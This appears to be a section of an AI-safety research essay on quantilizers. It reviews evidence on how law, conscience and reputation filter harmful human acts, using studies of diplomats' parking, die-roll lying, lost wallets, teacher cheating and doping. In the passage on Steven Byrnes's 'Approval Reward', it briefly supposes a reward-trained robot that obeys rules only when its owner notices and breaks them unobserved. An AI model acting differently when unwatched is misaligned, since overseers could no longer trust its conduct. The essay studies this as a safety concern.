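Researchers can rarely observe the same people with and without a legal penalty. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, found such a case among United Nations diplomats in New York. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity allowed them to ignore parking tickets. The city still issued the tickets, which left a record of offences that carried no punishment. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines totalling over $18 million.

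In October 2002, the State Department gave the city permission to remove the diplomatic plates from vehicles with three or more unpaid tickets. The city penalised 30 countries that month as a warning to the others. Unpaid violations then fell by about 98 per cent, from 0.9 a month for the average diplomat to 0.02. Some diplomats may have begun to pay their tickets, but estimates that include paid tickets still imply a fall of more than 90 per cent. The study has no comparison group of drivers whose penalties stayed the same, and violations had already dropped after the attacks of September 2001. Even so, the later fall was so large and sudden that enforcement is by far the most likely cause.

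The years of immunity also show how far people restrain themselves without a legal penalty to fear. Kuwait's diplomats averaged about 249 unpaid tickets each per year and Egypt's about 141, while those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had none. Fisman and Miguel compared these figures with countries' corruption ratings and found that a change from Nigeria's rating to Norway's went with about 80 per cent fewer violations. The relationship was loose, however, with a simple correlation of only 0.18, and diplomats from Colombia and Ecuador had no unpaid tickets despite their countries' poor ratings. Some small missions may have needed no more than the two legal parking spaces that each received at the UN.

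The relationship did not weaken when the analysis allowed for national income, which could matter because richer countries might have rented more parking spaces. It also held outside official business, for tickets issued between ten at night and six in the morning, more than five blocks from the UN.

After enforcement began, corruption ratings predicted about the same proportional differences in violations between countries as before. This suggests that the effects of the two filters, norms and enforcement, multiply. If a country's norms stop 80 per cent of violations and enforcement stops 98 per cent of the rest, 0.4 per cent remain.

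A record of diplomats' parking from 2003 would contain about one-fiftieth as many unpaid violations as one from before the change. The earlier record comes close to showing all the actions available to drivers, although conscience and reputation still restrained some of them.

The study provides less evidence about which violations continued. Nearly every ticket carried a fine of $55, whether the car was blocking a fire hydrant or standing at an expired meter, and nobody recorded how much the driver gained by stopping there. The rule on plates could well have filtered out violations regardless of how serious they were. It allowed each vehicle two unpaid tickets without consequence, and a sensible driver would save those for when a space mattered most.

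### Obedience without much to fear

Many people obey the law without calculating anything. According to a view associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, they do so mainly because they consider the law legitimate, meaning they accept the authorities' right to make and enforce rules. If that is right, Becker's calculation applies only to a minority, and the size of the penalty matters much less than the existence of the law.

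Some evidence suggests that laws can change behavior even when the penalties are trivial. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw's *Crime Because Punishment?* reviews a study of five Swiss cantons that repealed compulsory voting. The fines had usually been worth about a dollar or less, yet turnout fell by six to ten per cent after the repeals. Other studies found that more people complied after seat-belt laws, smoking bans and rules on dog waste were adopted, even where the penalties were minimal. Few people would vote just to avoid a one-dollar fine, so the laws probably changed what people thought was right or what they thought others expected of them.

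Bregant and colleagues caution that such studies measure only changes in law and conduct, and that researchers often assume the steps between. In their own experiments, which test one of those steps, people judged an act more harmful if they learned that it was punished. In earlier work, children aged five to eight overwhelmingly said that stealing was not bad in an imagined world where thieves always went unpunished. Legal penalties may therefore strengthen conscience as well as deter people, and someone who grew up without them might have a weaker conscience.

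A small penalty can also increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In a field study by Gneezy and Rustichini, Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. They seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra time.

Legitimacy cannot be the main explanation for what happened in New York or Denmark. New York's parking rules were no more legitimate in November 2002 than a year earlier, but violations almost disappeared. Danish taxpayers who received a threatening letter lived under the same tax law as those who did not. Diplomats are a hard case for the theory, since foreigners with immunity may never have felt bound by the city's rules. But some who obeyed at first later stopped. Before enforcement, violations increased the longer diplomats stayed in the city, especially among those from countries with little corruption.

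If half of all people obey on principle at every level of gain, the pass rate halves. Under the flat filter in the 1,000 choices, two harmful acts would remain instead of four, and the top harm share at q = 1% would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. Principle would remove harmful acts evenly across all levels of gain, but those left would still be the most profitable. This calculation assumes that people are as likely to obey on principle when they could gain a fortune as when they could gain a small convenience. The evidence on nominal penalties cannot support that assumption, because it comes from voting, seat belts and dog waste, where people gain very little by disobeying.

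### Harms that no penalty reaches

No single type of filter describes all legal penalties. Much everyday regulation relies on fixed or capped fines, which are flat. Damages set at a multiple of the gain are closer to proportional, as is tax enforcement, which depends heavily on who else reports the income. A rising filter is plausible for large offences that are easy to detect and carry heavy sentences, but neither the Danish nor the New York study shows one. A designer would need to know the pass rate across a wide range of gains, and none of these studies measures it.

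Legal penalties deter only illegal acts that someone might detect. If an act is lawful, or the person committing it has no chance of getting caught, the expected legal penalty is zero and the law does not filter the act out, however small the gain. Conscience or reputation may still hold people back.

The range of acts the law punishes changes over time. Becker notes how far legislation had expanded since 1900, to cover racial and other discrimination, collusion between businesses, jaywalking and the choice of building materials. Before such a law exists, no legal penalty keeps the conduct out of the records. The same is true of a new way to manipulate a market until legislators or courts respond, and a quantilizer trained on the records of the trader who invented it may rank the method near the top.

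Lawful harm can also replace illegal harm. Becker cites evidence that offenders switch from one offence to another when penalties change, and people can also switch to something the law permits. In the example of 1,000 choices, anyone who gave up a harmful act did something ordinary instead. Suppose instead that each of the 36 people whom the penalty deters finds a lawful act with the same gain and the same harm. Only four offences remain, so the crime figures fall sharply, but the data still contain 40 harmful acts. The top harm share at q = 1% is then 40 per cent under all three filters.

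Even without such switching, the top harm share would be as high as under the flat filter if the law stopped every illegal act but the four most profitable of the original 40 harmful acts were lawful. This is plausible, because people have the most reason to look for gaps in the law where the gains are largest.

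## Conscience and reputation: restraint when the law is absent

Where legal penalties don't reach, conscience and reputation are the only filters left. Conscience works even in secret, but reputation restrains people only when others might find out and they will still want something from those others. A trader who cheats a client the day before he retires has little to lose from a damaged reputation, though he may still feel guilty.

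Conscience and reputation can leave different harmful acts in the data. A person who cares only how others see him will still do harm in secret. If enough money can overcome a person's conscience, he will still commit the most profitable harmful acts, which a quantilizer ranks highest.

### Lies that nobody can catch

Much of the evidence comes from a simple experiment in which participants roll a die in private and report the number. The experimenter pays them according to the report, for example one Swiss franc for a one, five for a five and nothing for a six. No one can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports would be spread evenly over the six numbers, so a surplus of high-paying reports shows how much the group lied.

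Using this method, Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) estimated that about a fifth of participants lied as much as they could and about 39 per cent were honest. Another fifth lied partially, claiming a better number than they had rolled but not the best one.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 experiments of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They put the results on a scale where 0 is what a group would earn if everybody were honest and 1 is what it would earn if everybody claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, participants earned 62 cents on average, while honest people would have earned about 50 cents.

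About half of the participants were students, and the rest included bankers, nuns, children and representative samples of whole populations. Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people who cheated in such tasks were more likely to cheat outside the laboratory, so the behaviour is probably not just a product of the artificial setting.

These results show restraint without a legal penalty, but they don't show that conscience is the cause. People may avoid claiming the top payment because they worry the experimenter will suspect a lie, even if the experimenter could never prove it.

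### Being honest and looking honest

Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with about 1,600 students in Nottingham and Oxford to separate the two motives. In one of them, each participant drew a chip from an envelope of 50 and reported whether it was worth £4 or £10. The share of £10 chips was 10 per cent for some participants and 60 per cent for others.

A person who cares only about being honest has the same reason to tell the truth whether £10 chips are rare or common. Someone who wants to look honest has more reason not to lie when they are rare, because claiming to have drawn one is then more suspicious. About 131 people in each condition should have drawn a £4 chip. When £10 chips were rare, 80 people reported £4, which implies that 39 per cent of those who drew £4 lied. When £10 chips were common, only 43 reported £4, which implies that 67 per cent lied, and conscience alone can't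 explain a difference that large.

Another experiment changed what the experimenter could see. Some participants drew a number from one to ten out of an envelope and wrote it on a payment sheet. Others drew the number on a computer that recorded it, then took that many £1 coins from an envelope on the desk. The experimenter could later compare the missing coins with the recorded draw but could not tell who had sat at which desk. Participants overclaimed considerably less when the computer recorded the draw.

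The people at the recorded desks were anonymous and could suffer no consequences, yet they seem to have minded that someone would know a lie had been told, even if that person would never know who told it. Taking coins may also feel more like theft than writing down a number does, which could account for part of the difference.

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, also compared observed with unobserved outcomes. The most common lie was to claim the maximum, but some participants told smaller lies, and more did so when the experimenter could not see the true outcome. A wish to look honest explains this well, because a moderate claim can pass as honest only if the experimenter cannot check it.

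Reputation can't be the whole explanation either. Abeler and colleagues show that if people cared only about whether others believed them, they would often all give the same report, which never happened in the 90 studies. Only two of the explanations they tested fitted all the evidence, and in both, people want to be honest and also to look honest.

An experiment with 340 participants provided little support for the idea that people lie because they think others do. It raised participants' estimates of how many others had claimed £10 from 41 to 62 per cent on average. In the group with the higher estimates, 49 per cent then claimed £10 themselves, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more, so it does not rule out a small effect.

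### A price for lying and a price for suspicion

Abeler and colleagues illustrate the combined explanation with a formula for a die that pays from 1 to 6. The value of reporting r is

r − 3 × (1 if the report is a lie, 0 if it is true) − θ × Λ(r).

The 3 is how much a guilty conscience bothers a person, which this version makes the same for everyone. Λ(r) is the fraction of people reporting r who lied, and θ is how much a person minds looking like a liar, which varies between people from 0 to 12. When the formula is applied to everyone at once, about 37 per cent of those who report a six are lying, as are about 15 per cent of those who report a five. Nobody who reports four or less is lying.

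Suppose someone with an average θ of 6 rolls a one. Telling the truth is worth 1, claiming a six is worth 6 − 3 − 2.2, or about 0.8, and claiming a five is worth 5 − 3 − 0.9, or about 1.1. This person therefore tells a partial lie and claims a five. With the same conscience, someone with a θ of 2 would claim a six, and someone with a θ of 10 would tell the truth.

Anyone who rolls a three or more tells the truth, because lying would gain at most 3 and conscience alone costs that much. About 13 per cent of all participants lie. If the experimenter could see every roll, each liar would bear the full cost θ, and by the formula only about 4 per cent would lie.

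The predicted reports match the combined data closely, but that doesn't make the numbers a measurement of conscience, and Abeler and colleagues offer them as an illustration. Other researchers have proposed models in which everyone minds suspicion equally but people differ in conscience, and such models can also fit the data. The experiments therefore show that both motives matter, but not whether people differ more in conscience or in how much they mind suspicion.

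### How conscience responds to larger gains

For a quantilizer, the important question is how restraint changes as the gain grows. Conscience could be a fixed prohibition that no sum can overcome. It could impose a fixed amount of discomfort, so that a person refuses to lie for $5 but does so for $50. Or the discomfort could grow with the gain, because taking more feels worse.

*Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) sorts people by when they lie. "Ethical" people never lie, "economic" people lie whenever they gain from it, and everyone else lies only if the gain is large enough. Larger rewards should change the behaviour only of this last group.

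At first sight, experiments suggest that few people lie more when lying pays more. When Fischbacher and Heusi tripled the payments, the fraction of liars did not change significantly. In experiments by Mazar and colleagues, which Kajackaite and Gneezy review, people solved number puzzles and reported their own scores. They exaggerated somewhat when each correct answer paid 10 or 50 cents, but not when it paid $2.50 or $5.

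Across the 90 studies, the largest possible gain from lying ranged from cents to $50. Abeler and colleagues found that an extra dollar changed the average on their scale by −0.005 when they compared different studies and by +0.003 when they compared groups within the same study. Over a range of $50, these small effects would add up to a fall of about 0.25 or a rise of about 0.15, both large compared with the average of 0.234. The combined data rule out a sharp rise in lying as rewards grow, but the direction of any moderate change remains uncertain.

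Kajackaite and Gneezy suspected that the die-roll experiment hides the effect of money. A student who can earn $50 by reporting a five may wonder whether the roll is really private and what would happen if someone found out. This worry would grow with the reward and could offset its appeal.

They tested the idea with 1,200 participants, in groups of 75, and rewards of $1, $5, $20 and $50. In the ordinary version, participants rolled a die in private and received the reward if they reported a five. In the mind game, they thought of a number before rolling and received the reward if they said the roll matched it. Even a hidden camera could not have exposed a lie in the mind game, because only the participant knew which number they had thought of.

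Larger rewards did not increase lying in the ordinary version. In the mind game, people lied more than in the ordinary version at every level of reward, and their lying increased with the reward. For many participants, then, conscience does not prevent lying when the reward is large enough, and the fear of exposure had hidden this in the ordinary version.

Kajackaite and Gneezy describe the choice much as the filter model does. A person lies if the gain exceeds the combined weight of conscience, which is fixed, and fear of exposure, which they assume grows faster than the gain. In an invented example of a harmful act, conscience weighs 4 for everyone, and fear weighs a thirtieth of the square of the gain. Fear then weighs less than 1 for a gain of 5, but 30 for a gain of 30. People commit the harmful acts that gain them between about 5 and 25, and avoid smaller and larger ones.

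In the earlier example of 1,000 choices, the fear of exposure would keep every harmful act out of the top 1 per cent. Without it, people would commit all the harmful acts with gains of 5 or more, and the top harm share at q = 1% would return to 40 per cent. A conscience that deters only harmful acts with gains below a fixed level may therefore protect a quantilizer very little at the top of the ranking.

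People differ in how much they must gain before they will do harm, which softens this conclusion. Taking the die-roll results as a loose guide, suppose that 40 per cent of people never do harm, 20 per cent do it whenever it pays, and the other 40 per cent do it only above a threshold gain, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 40. The pass rate then rises from 21 per cent at a gain of 1 to 60 per cent at a gain of 40. Conscience stops about six in ten harmful acts overall, but it reduces the top harm share at q = 1% only from 40 to about 28 per cent. The calculation also assumes that people who are honest when $5 is at stake would stay honest for any sum, which no laboratory can afford to test.

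People may need less incentive to do wrong when they are told the act is legal. Kajackaite and Gneezy describe an experiment by Gibson and colleagues in which participants played company directors reporting their earnings. The experimenters told them that a false report was legal. As the gain from misreporting grew, the share of false reports rose from 18 to 79 per cent. The experiment also differed from the die-roll experiments in that each participant made several choices and could easily compare the rewards. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that people take some of their sense of right and wrong from the law, and it suggests that conscience may restrain people less from lawful harm than from illegal harm.

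### Lost wallets

The best evidence that discomfort can grow faster than the gain comes from outside the laboratory. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), research assistants in 355 cities in 40 countries handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar institutions. They told an employee they had found the wallet on the street, then left. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held money worth $13.45, adjusted to local prices.

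Employees contacted the owner of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. In 38 of the 40 countries, they reported wallets with money more often. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, Cohn and colleagues added a third amount, $94.15, and the rate rose again. Neither the public nor professional economists foresaw this when asked to predict the American results.

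| Money in the wallet | Wallets reported, three countries together | Public's prediction, United States | Economists' prediction, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Fear of the law does not seem to explain the pattern. Security cameras, other people at the desk and differences between American states' laws on lost property did not account for the effect of the money. Employees who reported wallets did not keep the cash either, since the wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98 per cent of it. Survey respondents did not expect a larger reward for returning a larger sum.

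Cohn and colleagues instead propose two motives, concern for the owner and what they call theft aversion, the discomfort of seeing oneself as a thief. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money and a key than one with the same money and no key, which suggests concern for the owner because a stranger's key is worth nothing to the finder. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, but the key did not reliably change this feeling.

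The share of employees who failed to report the wallet fell from 39 per cent at $13.45 to 28 per cent at $94.15. If that share stands in for the pass rate, this is a rising filter, which keeps harmful acts away from the top of the ranking. The wallets without money are less informative, because an employee who ignores one gains little except not having to write an email. Some of the increase in reporting between no money and $13.45 may come from people who would never have stolen anything but needed a reason to bother reporting the wallet.

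It is unclear how far the finding extends beyond front desks. Scientific American points out that the study doesn't show what happens to wallets that passersby find on the street. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics website, adds that the person who handed in the wallet had apparently just passed up the chance to keep it, an example that may have encouraged the employee to be honest too. Employees also have jobs to protect, and a stranger knew where the wallet was. The checks on cameras and bystanders make these pressures a less likely explanation for the effect of the money, but they don't rule them out.

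In the wallet experiments, every extra dollar that the employee could take was also a dollar that a named person would miss. Many profitable harms lack this connection. A trader who manipulates a price may take a fraction of a cent from each of a million strangers, and a factory owner who saves money on filters may never learn whose lungs suffer. In the die-roll experiments, where the money usually came from the experimenter, Fischbacher and Heusi found that people lied only slightly less when their lies harmed other participants. Abeler and colleagues likewise report very similar behaviour in almost a dozen studies where the money came from another participant.

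These differences help reconcile the mind game results with the wallet results. In the mind game, a larger reward makes the same small lie more profitable, and most of the people who change their behaviour act as if their reluctance to lie stays the same whatever the reward. With a wallet, a larger sum also makes keeping it seem worse to the finder, so reluctance rises with the gain and can outweigh it. Conscience can therefore rule out an act entirely for one person but create only a limited reluctance in another, and the strength of that reluctance can depend on whether a bigger gain looks like a bigger wrong. The largest sums were $50 and $94, so neither result is strong evidence of how people would act with a fortune at stake.

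Honesty also varies greatly between countries. Average reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent, and differences in national income explained only part of this. The effect of adding money was about the same size in countries with low and high rates. Human data from two countries could therefore contain very different amounts of harm even if people in both respond similarly to temptation.

Abeler and colleagues also warn that people with few scruples may choose to enter situations where lying pays. The honesty of a representative sample of the public may therefore be a poor guide to the honesty of people who trade large sums or set the prices of scarce medicines.

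### Reputation among trading partners

Laboratory audiences are strangers who soon forget the participant. In business, the audience includes customers, lenders, suppliers and employers, who can withdraw or demand better terms. Their reaction can do far more harm than embarrassment, but their own interests limit how they react.

A lender who learns that a company falsified its accounts can refuse its next loan or charge a higher rate, and she needs no moral conviction to do so. If she learns instead that the company poisoned a distant river, she has much less reason to doubt that it will repay her. People who live by the river may be furious, but if they neither buy from the company nor lend to it, they have no business to withdraw. On this reasoning, reputation should restrain harm to trading partners far more than harm to third parties.

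Testing the explanation means separating the losses that are combined when a company's share price falls after a scandal. For example, a company worth 100 might inflate its accounts until investors value it at 120, then fall to 85 after the exposure. Of the 35 lost, 20 only corrects the false figures. If investors expect 5 in fines and damages, the remaining 10 reflects lost trust. For a polluter, there may be no false figures to correct, so one would subtract only the expected fines and clean-up costs. Little should then remain if partners punish only what threatens them, but if they punish wrongdoing in general, the remainder should grow with the harm, whoever suffers it.

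Even a clear difference could have other causes. Lenders read accounts more closely than reports on water quality, so they may learn of false accounts sooner. Pollution may also be partly lawful, and the public may blame a company less for it. The best comparison would be between equally well-known offences that do the same amount of damage to different victims.

How well reputation deters fraud also depends on how much business the supplier still expects. If a supplier expects to earn 50 from a customer over the coming years and sees an even chance of discovery, cheating costs an expected 25 in lost business, and any fraud that gains more than 25 pays. Once a fraud is serious enough to make the customer leave, a larger one loses no more of that customer's business, so reputation acts as a flat filter. A larger fraud can cost more if it attracts more attention or frightens away other customers,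 but never more than all the business the supplier still expects. Someone about to retire, sell the firm or leave the country may expect very little.

Conscience and reputation are therefore both weak restraints when harming third parties brings large gains. The victims can't easily retaliate through trade, and the person who profits may never picture them clearly enough to feel like a thief. Abeler and colleagues recommend making it harder for people to keep a good name while lying, for example through transparency or public naming. This would help most where the audience cares about the victims.

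### Imagined approval

Some people punish wrongdoers who have done nothing to them personally, and some feel ashamed of acts that nobody saw. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that an innate reward for approval in the human brain explains both. This is a hypothesis, and he says that researchers don't yet know the details of how the reward works in humans.

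Byrnes treats the brain as a system that learns from rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. A response he calls Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. It makes a person feel good when the other seems pleased and bad when the other seems displeased. The response then spreads to similar situations, including those where the other person is absent and her reaction is only imagined. This account is a hypothesis, including its claim that the response originates in a few cell groups in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain.

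In Byrnes's account, the reward responds to thoughts and plans as well as to actions. Someone considering a fraud feels shame at what friends would think, even though the friends can't see the plan, because the person's own brain registers it. People therefore come to take pride in following rules when alone. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it obeying a rule. He expects this robot to want its owner to notice it obeying, and to break the rule if it could do so unnoticed.

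If Byrnes is right, conscience and reputation have a common source, and the experiments offer some support for this. Imagined disapproval would easily explain why the participants whose draws the computer recorded behaved as if someone's opinion of them mattered, even though they were anonymous. The mind game is harder to explain this way, because people lied more when no one could ever find out, although their imagined friends would still have known. Byrnes could explain this by saying that the reward is strongest with a real audience and weaker with an imagined one, but a hypothesis that allows for either result gains little support from them. It also doesn't predict whether the discomfort should grow with the sum.

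The trading-partner explanation would be a better test. According to Byrnes, people take pride in punishing norm-breakers and spend their own resources to do it. If so, customers and lenders should turn against a polluter even when they are safe from the pollution. If they react only to threats to themselves, approval does less to sustain reputation in business than his account implies.

Byrnes rejects several other explanations of why people don't pursue their goals ruthlessly. One is that humans aren't clever or reflective enough, and another is that evolution built the mind from separate modules. A third, shard theory, holds that a person's values are a collection of learned drives that different situations trigger. He calls such accounts wrong, vague or otherwise unsatisfying, but gives little detailed argument against them here. He also disputes the common view that selfish urges come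 from human nature and higher aims from reason. In his account, both come from innate rewards, and the aims people are proud of are mostly those that would impress the people they admire.

Byrnes argues against the idea that well-designed institutions could keep purely selfish people in line. Equally selfish people would have to watch the police, judges and tax officials, and those watchers would need watchers of their own, without end. He adds that copying a well-run country's constitution doesn't make a corrupt society honest. He roughly estimates that 99 per cent of people care about norms for their own sake, which lets them contain the rest. The New York parking data show that enforcement can change behaviour almost immediately where norms have failed, but Byrnes could answer that the city's officials had to be willing to enforce the rule.

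Byrnes thinks that whether an AI system would have anything like Approval Reward depends on its design. Large language models learn largely by imitating people, so they show some of the same behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour would last as the models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, because he does not expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Others dispute that forecast. Agents that learn from a programmed reward would lack Approval Reward unless someone deliberately built it in, and he says nobody yet knows how. He believes the usual theory of agents that maximise a fixed measure of value does not allow for it.

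Byrnes strongly doubts that such a reward would make an AGI safe, though he knows of no proof that it couldn't. A reader of his post described one way it might fail. After replacing the people whose approval he imagined with a fictional character of his own choosing, the reader felt proud of selfish acts that would never have made him proud before. This is a single anecdote, but ordinary working life may produce a milder version of this change. If conscience depends on imagined approval, it restrains only what a person's own circle would condemn. Traders whose colleagues admire a clever way of squeezing a market may feel proud when they carry it out, leaving only the law to keep the most profitable examples out of the data.

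## Harm among the highest-scoring human actions

People lie less than they could even when nobody can catch them, but the lies they still tell may be concentrated where lying gains them the most, among the high-scoring actions a quantilizer samples from. To test this, researchers need to measure both the score and the wrongdoing, and people usually hide the wrongdoing. A few cases come close to providing both measurements, but in some of them researchers identified the wrongdoers partly by looking for unusually high scores. That method would put wrongdoing at the top of the ranking even if it were spread evenly across all scores.

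### Lies among the top die rolls

The private die-roll experiment gives the clearest figures. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, report that 34.96 per cent of 389 first-time participants claimed the top payment of 5 francs, although only about one in six, or 16.67 per cent, should have rolled a five. If s is the share of people who claim the top payment, the fraction of lies among their claims is at least

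(s − 1/6) / s.

With s = 0.3496, this comes to 52.3 per cent. The figure is a lower bound because it assumes that everyone who rolled a five claimed it. If some of them claimed less, liars made an even larger share of the top claims. Luck is unlikely to explain the result, since about 65 people should have rolled a five and 136 claimed one. Even if 80 people had rolled a five, which would be unusually lucky, 41 per cent of the top claims would have been false.

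Suppose a quantilizer copies these students and ranks their reports by payment. With q = 0.35, it draws from the 136 top claims, so at least half of its reports are lies. A smaller q makes no difference, because all the top claims earn the same maximum payment of 5 francs.

Claims of 4 francs were also more common than chance would produce, at 27.25 per cent. The surpluses at 4 and 5 francs are 10.6 and 18.3 percentage points, so at least 28.9 per cent of all reports were lies. The table gives these lower bounds and those for 111 people on their second visit, when the share claiming 5 francs had risen from 32 to 52 per cent.

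| Reports | Least share of lies, first-time participants | Least share of lies, second visit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 francs | 52% | 68% |
| 4 or 5 francs | 46% | 57% |
| All reports | 29% | 44% |

The comparison is less certain than the figure for the top claims, because this method detects lies only where a claim is more common than honest reporting would make it. Claims of 1 franc were rarer than that, so the calculation misses anyone who rolled a six, which paid nothing, and claimed 1 franc. The true average could therefore be well above 29 per cent.

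An estimated 39 per cent of participants were honest whatever they rolled. If all the others lied whenever they rolled anything other than a five, 51 per cent of all reports would be lies. This extreme assumption gives a rough upper limit, which is still slightly below the 52 per cent among top claims. Lies were therefore probably more common at the top, but the gap may be much smaller than the lower bounds suggest.

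Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 students choose any payment from 0 to 5 francs without rolling a die, which suggests what people would claim if they had no reluctance to lie. Of these students, 85 per cent took 5 francs. If people with a die had claimed 5 francs that often, at least 80 per cent of the top claims would have been lies. By this rough estimate, based on only 34 students, reluctance to lie reduced the share of top claims that were lies from about 80 to 52 per cent. The human data therefore understate how often unrestrained people would lie for the top payment, even though about half of the top claims in those data are false.

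### Teachers who changed test answers

Unlike people reporting a die roll, teachers have an honest way to improve their results, which is to teach better. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools, using pupils' answers to every question on reading and mathematics tests between 1993 and 2000. From 1996, the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading. It also began to hold back pupils in some grades if they failed to meet minimum standards. Some staff responded by changing pupils' answers or giving them the correct ones.

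Jacob and Levitt inferred cheating from a combination of two signs. The first was an unusual swing in test scores, with a large gain for a class one year and a small gain or a loss the next. Pupils learn nothing when someone alters their answers, so the gain should disappear on a later test. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers. If fifteen pupils in a weak class all give the same correct answers to the last five questions, which are usually the hardest, someone may have filled them in. Jacob and Levitt also looked for classes whose pupils gave unusually similar answers, or missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

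Either sign can have an innocent explanation. In most classes the two were only weakly related, but large swings in scores were far more common among classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt calculated how many classes would show both signs if the relationship stayed weak among those classes too, and treated the surplus as cheating. They estimated that between 1.1 and 2.1 per cent of classes cheated on a given test, depending on how extreme the signs had to be, and that between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent cheated on at least one of the four tests pupils took each year.

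Dividing the estimated number of cheating classes by the number of classes with equally large swings shows how common cheating was among them.

| Classes ranked by the swing in their scores | Estimated share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Top 20% | 6.5–10.5% |
| Top 10% | 13–21% |
| Top 5% | 22–36% |

Cheating seems to be far more common at the top than on average, but much of this comparison is circular. A class counts as cheating only if its scores have swung unusually, so the estimates leave out any cheating class below the top fifth. This definition makes the rate in the top fifth five times the estimated overall rate, which is also the most that the cost bound allows at q = 20%.

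About 85 per cent of the cheating that Jacob and Levitt found in the top fifth of classes was in the top twentieth, a concentration that their method did not require. Their ranking uses both the year's gain in scores and the fall the following year, which helps to separate cheats from good teachers. An agent that ranked classes only by this year's gain would mix the two groups, so it might find a smaller share of cheats at the top.

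Jacob and Levitt also tested how much cheating their method missed by altering pupils' answers. The method detected the change only 4 per cent of the time when they altered three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, and less than 60 per cent of the time when they altered six answers for half the class. It missed many classes because their scores had been rising so slowly that even the altered answers did not produce a remarkable gain. Cheating among ordinary scorers is therefore hard to find with this method, however common it is.

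### What happened when pupils sat the test again

A second test under close supervision is a more direct check. Jacob and Levitt (2002) describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* how they helped the Chicago school authorities choose 117 classes to retest a few weeks after the spring 2002 tests. Specially trained staff supervised the retest and kept the answer sheets away from teachers. The table shows the gains in reading since the previous year, in points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

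| Type of class | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| No large gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | Not retested |

The classes in the first row lost more than a year's progress when nobody could alter their answers. Those in the second row kept all their gains, so teachers could produce unusually high gains honestly. A quantilizer that ranked teaching methods by pupils' gains would place the methods used in both kinds of class near the top.

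The third row shows that cheating classes do not always end up among the highest scorers. These classes had learned little during the year, so cheating lifted them only slightly above the city's average, and the agent would seldom pick them. Jacob and Levitt suspected that the teachers were hiding a poor year.

The retest can't show what fraction of all high-scoring classes cheated, because the researchers chose most of the classes for their suspicious answers. They chose only 24 at random, which is too few to estimate that fraction. If the cheating rate were 5 per cent, about one of the 24 would have cheated.

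School officials' own checks had a similar problem. They used to choose classes for retesting mostly at random, but in the years before 2002 they concentrated on those with the largest gains. Checks of that kind find cheating among classes with large gains because officials retest few others.

The 2002 selection also depended partly on large gains, because the following year's scores did not yet exist. Jacob and Levitt warn that this favours classes with large genuine gains. In mathematics, the classes they most suspected still showed an above-average gain after the retest, 19.3 points compared with 16.9 for the city. They doubt this means that good teachers cheat more, because their earlier method found cheating concentrated in the weakest schools and classes.

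### Doping and medals

Researchers can measure doping without looking at an athlete's results, which avoids the circularity in the school data, but athletes have strong reasons to deny it. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich et al., 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 athletes at two competitions in 2011, which used a method that protected anyone who confessed.

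In such a survey, each athlete uses a random device that selects either a question about doping or a harmless one, such as whether their birthday falls in spring. Only the athlete knows which question they answered, but the researchers know how often the device selects each. Suppose it selects the doping question two times in three, and half of all athletes would answer yes to the harmless one. If 40 per cent of all answers are yes, the harmless question accounts for 16.7 percentage points. The remaining 23.3 points come from the two-thirds who answered the doping question, which implies that 35 per cent of athletes had doped.

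Ulrich and colleagues estimated from a survey that 43.6 per cent of athletes at the World Championships in Athletics and 57.1 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous year. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a review, reports that official drug tests at the same events were positive in only 0.5 and 3.6 per cent of cases.

A different survey method produced much lower estimates for the same events. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) analysed a survey in which athletes saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement has an even chance of being true, so an average count of 2.2 would imply that 20 per cent had doped. This method gave 21.2 per cent at the World Championships and 10.6 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games, whereas the other method had given the Pan-Arab Games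 the higher figure.

Petróczi and colleagues found signs that about 32 per cent of respondents at the World Championships had not followed the instructions, and they urge caution about both sets of estimates. A reply, *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, defends the higher figures, putting the rates at no less than 30 and 45 per cent and arguing that the answers to the five statements fit rates that high equally well.

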